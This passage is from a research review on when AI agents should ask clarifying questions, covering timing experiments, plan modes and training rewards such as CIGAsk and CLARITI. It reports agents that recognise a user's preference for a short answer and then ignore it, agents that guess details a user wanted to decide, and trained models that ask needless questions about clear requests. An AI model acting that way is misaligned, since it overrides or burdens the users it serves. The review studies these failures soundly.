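Clarification past the midpoint of a task sometimes helped in Gulati and colleagues' experiments. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that delaying any type of clarification that long gives worse results than never asking. In program repair, supplying a constraint 90% of the way through gave a score of 0.68, against 0.56 without it, and late goals and inputs also helped. With online tools, late goals made almost no difference, and supplying inputs at 90% gave worse results than not supplying them (0.25 against 0.33).

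A late answer can make the work worse. One office task required a budget report with all figures in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the figures they had already produced, and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

The program-repair results may make late answers look too good, though. Some of these tasks took a model only one action with the full instruction, so all five messages, including the "late" ones, arrived at the same moment.

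The samples are also small. For missing goals with online tools, the drop from 0.50 to 0.44 reflects a single case, with eight successes out of 18 instead of nine. In program repair, agents that received a missing input at the 10% point did better than agents that had it from the start, which the researchers attributed mainly to chance. Supplying the missing detail was significantly better, statistically, than never supplying it only for critical goals and constraints, and only up to the 30% point. The office tasks provided little evidence because agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions.

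Wasted work gives a more consistent reason to ask early. Agents had taken more actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken when the message came later. In office tasks, these made up 0% of the actions before the message when it came 10% of the way through the task, and 22% when it came 90% of the way through. In program repair, their number rose from 0.7 to 10.4 between the same points. These figures overstate the waste, because they include exploration that may have taught the agent something useful.

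### When models chose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents could question a simulated user whenever they liked, with 100 sessions for each model:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | None asked |

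The models were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask the user for it, which makes Gemini 3 Flash's silence more striking. Asking more questions was not associated with more success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%. Newer models have replaced all three.

Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that no model asked at the best time is doubtful for these tasks. In their own experiment, success rates in office work were 8% to 12% when a missing goal was supplied, whatever the timing, and 12% when it was never supplied. The evidence that goals help most when supplied early comes mainly from the online-tool tasks, which these sessions didn't include. The sessions therefore can't show that a first question near the midpoint came too late, though it may well have.

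### Asking before the work begins

Court interpreters can deal with some doubts before a hearing, when no one is waiting for them. Under the Judicial Council of California's standards, a court should authorise the interpreter to interview a witness beforehand if the interpreter needs to clarify things like dialect, slang or technical terms. Lawyers may attend, and the interpreter mustn't discuss the case. An interpreter who hasn't had an interview can ask the court for a few moments to get used to the witness's speech.

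In the interview, the interpreter learns how the witness talks, which affects every answer. Questions about what a particular answer means wait until the hearing. An interpreter might learn in the interview that this witness says "foot" for the whole leg, but couldn't find out in advance which tool the witness will mean by "pinzas."

NCIHC's draft recommends that medical interpreters meet briefly with the clinician before an appointment, when they can ask for a summary of the patient's situation and the goals of the conversation. Before the family meeting about "comfort measures only", an interpreter could have learned this way that the team planned to stop chemotherapy, and might not have needed to interrupt in front of the family.

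Coding agents have a similar stage, called plan mode. Anthropic's Claude Code explores the program and asks multiple-choice questions before it proposes a plan, and it can't edit files until the user accepts the plan. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version, which also restricts the agent to reading while it plans. The agent explores before it asks questions and makes changes only afterward, which guards against both of the errors that Pu and colleagues define. Corrections also take little work at this stage, because "changing course is still a matter of editing a document", as Anthropic puts it.

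The strongest evidence for asking first comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and had a language model play the client. In one set-up, the agent asked its questions, ended the conversation and then built the software alone. In another, it could ask at any time while building. These are the percentages of tasks on which the software passed every test:

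| Model | No questions | Questions at any time | Questions only before building | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

This is surprising, because an agent that can ask at any time can also ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that when answers arrive in the middle of coding, the agent confuses its old assumptions with the current requirements. It may also be that an agent with a separate stage for questions asks more thoroughly because it has nothing else to do. Either explanation would fit the finding that agents also scored lower when quizzed on what the client wanted if they had mixed questions with coding. The researchers made this comparison with only two fairly cheap models, so stronger ones might cope better with late answers.

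Questions asked before starting don't uncover all of a task's requirements. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, agents ended the question stage with full answers about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average. In the original conversations between real clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the period, and the rest came up later. An agent should therefore settle what it can before starting, but still be able to ask when something new comes up.

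Planning may also change the user's experience more than the result. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people make spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. With plan mode, people answered more questions at the start and made fewer corrections afterwards, and they preferred it. But the finished spreadsheets weren't notably different. For open-ended work that is easy to change, early questions and later corrections may produce similar results.

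### Grouping questions

An agent that puts several questions in one message interrupts the user only once. This works if the agent has already looked for the answers and no question depends on the answer to another.

Kumar and colleagues' prototype groups its questions and lets the user skip any of them. It never repeats a skipped question. If it needs the answer, it makes an assumption and shows it in the plan. In the researchers' example, a woman planning a household budget skips a question about charts because she has no opinion, then sees the plan and decides she wants a chart. She can also have the agent carry out only the first few steps so that she can check the result before it continues.

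### Working while the question waits

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for a missing detail, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can be better for an agent to ask sooner, even if it has other work it could do first.

In one of their cases, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for sending a question and 1 for answering it. A search takes one period, carries a penalty of 0.1 and has an even chance of finding the answer. A second search would be pointless. The person is available in half of the periods.

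1. If the agent has no other work, searching first costs 3.1 on average and asking first costs 3.3, so it should search.
2. If it also has one period of other work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, so it should ask.

The second margin is small, but it favors asking before searching. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search. An agent with other work can do that work while the person answers, whereas a search would delay it. If the person turns out to be busy, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. If it couldn't withdraw the question, it should search first.

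The agent also has to use an answer that arrives while it is working. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents a method that lets existing models, without further training, take in a missing detail while still reasoning about a maths problem or an image. In the image tasks, some details arrived after the agent had already answered.

When several agents share one person, the best order for answering their questions depends on all the agents. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one agent has an urgent task but will probably find its answer in the records, while a second agent probably won't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent arrives with a question only the person can answer, the second agent's question should go first. The urgent agent can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds its answer, the person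 is free to help the third agent.

The agents in Wang and colleagues' model never act on a guess, so the model can't show when acting on a stated assumption would be better than waiting. It also allows only one answer per period, while people often answer several questions in one check-in and then leave. An agent working with such users should have its questions ready before the next check-in, because a question it thinks of ten minutes afterward may wait until the following day.

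## Whether training can make models ask at the right times

Models often notice that a request is unclear but answer it anyway, which may be partly because of how developers train them. In preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce more replies like the one they preferred. If the message is "Who won the US Open?", one reply might name the men's champion while the other asks whether the user means the men's or women's singles. Raters may prefer the first because it looks complete and they never see the conversation that the second would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models rarely ask.

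Rewarding models only for finishing tasks doesn't teach them to ask at the right times. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the faulty parts of programs from vague requests. When they rewarded only correct results, the model's task score rose from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100. But the share of sessions that required little effort from the user stayed at about 43%, and the model followed users' preferences about questions less often than before.

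### How seldom models check what people mean

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which someone was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. They had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point, then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. Clarifying questions appeared in only 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 0.6% of GPT-3.5's.

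The researchers also tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, at ten points during preference training. The longer the model trained, the less the placement of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. It asked too few clarifying questions to show whether training changed how many it asked. In the training data, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones.

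Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary made it ask more, but not at better times. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. The timing of its clarifying questions agreed with people's timing slightly less than would be expected by chance.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chat logs, found that AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. Users and assistants have different roles, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. People who played the assistant in a separate set of conversations also clarified in 2% of turns. The correction rate is better evidence of a problem. Users corrected the AI assistants in 18% of turns, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant, though the tasks differed somewhat.

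The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real prompts. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a suitable question in only about 2% of the cases that called for one, and correctly asked no question in 96% of the others.

Some newer models ask more often. In the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, users often left requirements unsaid. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%.

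### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the reply. Suppose three people ask who won the US Open, two meaning the men's singles and one the women's:

1. The model drafts a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
2. The direct answer names the men's champion. It satisfies two of the three people, so it scores 0.67.
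3. For each question, simulated users reply according to what they meant, and the model answers each of them. If all three get the right name, the question scores 1.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. A tie goes to the direct answer, so a model that knows only the men's champion learns not to ask.

The researchers trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Among the versions that always asked a clarifying question, those trained with this method scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher out of 100 than those trained on ratings of single replies.

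The evidence that the models learned when to ask is weaker. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask, the training raised its rate of asking from 12% to 56% and its score from 21.3 to 24.3. But asking at random at the same rate scored 23.4, so most of the gain came from asking more questions, or better ones, rather than from choosing when to ask. The published accuracy figures imply that the model asked for clarification on roughly 58% of ambiguous questions and 53% of clear ones.

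Some of the benefit of asking may also have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Scores rose even on unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user could see the correct answer. The researchers gave no credit for replies that stated it outright, but other replies could still have pointed towards it.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for longer conversations. A simulated user continued the conversation after each candidate reply, and the reward depended on the quality of the final result, the length of the conversation, and another model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. One trained version solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. Their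 coding success rates were 13.0% and 11.0%, respectively.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 people who were writing short documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. But participants had to exchange messages with the assistant for at least eight turns, so the result may not apply to someone who gives an agent a job and leaves.

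Needless questions became more common after training. On an unfamiliar reading test, the version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some people in the writing study complained of being asked for information they had already given.

### Rewarding questions whose answers help

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question for how much the user's answer helps the model reach the correct result. One of their examples is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, calculates the information gain (IG) from the user's reply:

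IG = log P(correct result, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct result, given the same conversation without the reply)

P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct result, and the logarithm is natural. Subtracting the two logarithms gives the logarithm of their ratio, so doubling the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 earns as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. The program limits IG to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward. Here are three cases with invented probabilities:

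| User's reply | P without it | P with it | IG | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2019" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| "I mean the carryforward" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "2018", by mistake | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The copy of the model that scores the questions has to stay frozen because its scores would otherwise shift as the model changed. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions during training, the trained model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

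This reward can improve the questions a model asks, but a model that never asks gets nothing from it. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward for the decision to ask, using labels in the training data that show which requests are ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward is asymmetric because asking about an ambiguous request earns 0.3, while not asking about a clear one earns nothing. The model is also rewarded for the accuracy of its final answer. Based on the table alone, it should ask when it thinks the chance of ambiguity is above one third, since at one third both choices have an expected reward of −0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be.

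The main tests used questions about financial tables and text. Li and colleagues trained three base models with the same method:

| Base model | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.774 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.2% | 4.4% | 0.709 |

Before this stage of training, the Qwen model never asked and scored 0.581. Afterwards it could clearly tell ambiguous requests from unambiguous ones, but it also asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were unambiguous. For Gemma, only about one in six were, which suggests that the choice of base model matters a lot.

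Both rewards contributed. Without the second one, Qwen asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked for clarification on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A question about something important is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this when training CLARITI, a model that asks questions about software faults before a separate agent repairs them. They first measured which kinds of missing information were most closely associated with failed repairs, and found that error messages and similar evidence of the fault ranked highest.

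They then trained Qwen3 8B with a reward in four stages. A set of questions has to pass each stage before it can earn anything from the next:

1. The bug report doesn't already answer the questions.
2. The questions differ from one another and from those the model asks about other faults.
3. The user can answer them. The program checks whether the answers appear in the full report, from which the researchers have removed details to make the unclear version.
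4. They concern the kinds of information most closely linked to successful repairs.

The four stages count equally in the final reward. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

| Source of questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after learning from examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

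CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It repaired only three more faults than GPT-5, so the reduction in questions is the more important result. About 26% of its questions were for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

However, the full reports contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, roughly the same share as for GPT-5. CLARITI asked nearly two unhelpful questions per report, compared with about three for GPT-5 and one for the Qwen model before the reward training. The reward training thus increased the number of useless questions as well as useful ones. Every report in the test was missing information, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would ask nothing when a report was complete. It did ask nothing about one fault, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions about it.

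### Simulated users and unfamiliar tasks

All three remedies depend on simulated users who know what they want and usually say so when asked. The planning experiment by Tang and colleagues showed that real people leave out more. A model trained only with simulated users may therefore overestimate how much it will learn by asking.

CIGAsk's results depend heavily on the simulated user. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a much smaller model, the trained Qwen model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The smaller simulated user had replied correctly in just one of the eight cases that the researchers checked. Asking less is sensible if answers are that unreliable, but the model would also ask less when talking to people who answer well.

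If a simulated user reveals everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", the model learns to ask vague questions. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this with a simulated user that gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They trained it on retail tasks and then tested it on airline tasks as well.

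The training transferred to some extent. Averaged over five agents, success on airline tasks rose from 24.5% without questions to 29.9% with the trained model's questions. With one of the agents, the trained model stepped in 1.3 times per task across both kinds of work, down from 4.2 before training. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because both kinds of work involved customer service, and it included only 50 airline tasks.

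CIGAsk's transfer results are harder to interpret. The Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge sets it hadn't been trained on. Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign of restraint. But the second set came from Natural Questions, and Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators found about 56% of its questions ambiguous, so the model may have missed most of the cases where it should have asked.

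### Users who differ in patience

Even a model that learns well from an average user will ask some people too many questions and others too few. Developers can instead adjust the penalty for asking to suit each user, as in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025). The model can ask, answer directly or answer several interpretations of the request. Each question reduces its reward by the chosen penalty, so training takes into account both the benefit of asking and the burden on the user.

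According to figures that Li and colleagues quote, this method asked clarifying questions about 43% of the ambiguous financial requests and 21% of the clear ones. An adjustable penalty for asking can therefore control how often a model asks without making it good at choosing when.

Another approach is to train on many different user preferences about questions. Sun and colleagues created 20, such as wanting no questions or wanting them only at the beginning, and used 12 to train Seed-OSS-36B. The model lost 0.1 points for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one the user would have to research. It earned 0.05 for fully respecting the user's preference and lost points for violating it.

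Across all 20 preferences, the model's adherence on software tasks rose from 69% to 89%. When the researchers removed the reward for following preferences but kept the others, adherence fell to 47%, so penalising burdensome questions was not enough to teach the model what individual users wanted. However, the adherence score covers only runs in which the model asked something, so it leaves out cases where a user wanted no questions and the model asked none.

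Agents can also infer preferences from a user's past behaviour. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found that agents with more of the user's history asked fewer needless questions but were no better at recognising what the history left unresolved. Telling them to look for such gaps before starting led them to ask more useful questions but also more needless ones.

The simplest solution is to let users say how they want the agent to behave. *PrefIx* (2026) has separate settings for users who want to confirm every action and users who want the agent to act automatically. But an agent may not follow a preference even when it recognizes it. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), one agent correctly identified that a simulated user wanted a short answer, then wrote a long one that included six numbered steps.

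In another example from that test, the agent added an errand to a user's calendar and said it had filled in two details itself. The simulated user replied that the agent should have asked about the arrival time "instead of just guessing". Stating an assumption may not be enough for someone who wants to make such decisions themselves. A single setting probably won't be enough either, because the same person might want to choose an arrival time but leave the wording of the calendar entry to the agent.

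### How to tell judgement from a habit of asking

Researchers could build on Zhang, Knox and Choi's comparison with random asking by giving a trained agent two batches of 100 tasks. In the first batch 20 tasks would need a question, and in the second 80 would, but the agent wouldn't be told these proportions. An agent that asks on 80% of the tasks that need a question and 10% of the others would ask on 24 tasks in the first batch and 66 in the second. An agent that asks at a fixed rate would ask about equally often in both.

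For comparison, a program would choose at random when to ask, with the same total number of questions in each batch. The trained agent would write the questions in both conditions, so only the timing would differ. Real people would answer them, and the tasks would include kinds of work that were not in the training. If the agent beat random timing only on familiar work, it would probably have learned cues specific to that work, such as a missing year in a question about accounts.

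The researchers would also need to vary the stakes and the user while keeping the ambiguity the same. Each unclear task would have one version where a mistake was easy to undo and another where it was permanent. Some users would accept several questions and others only one. An agent with good judgement would ask more often before permanent actions, and if it could ask only one question, it would ask about the missing detail where a wrong guess could do the most damage. An agent that asked the same questions in every version would have learned to recognise ambiguity but not to judge when a question is worth asking.
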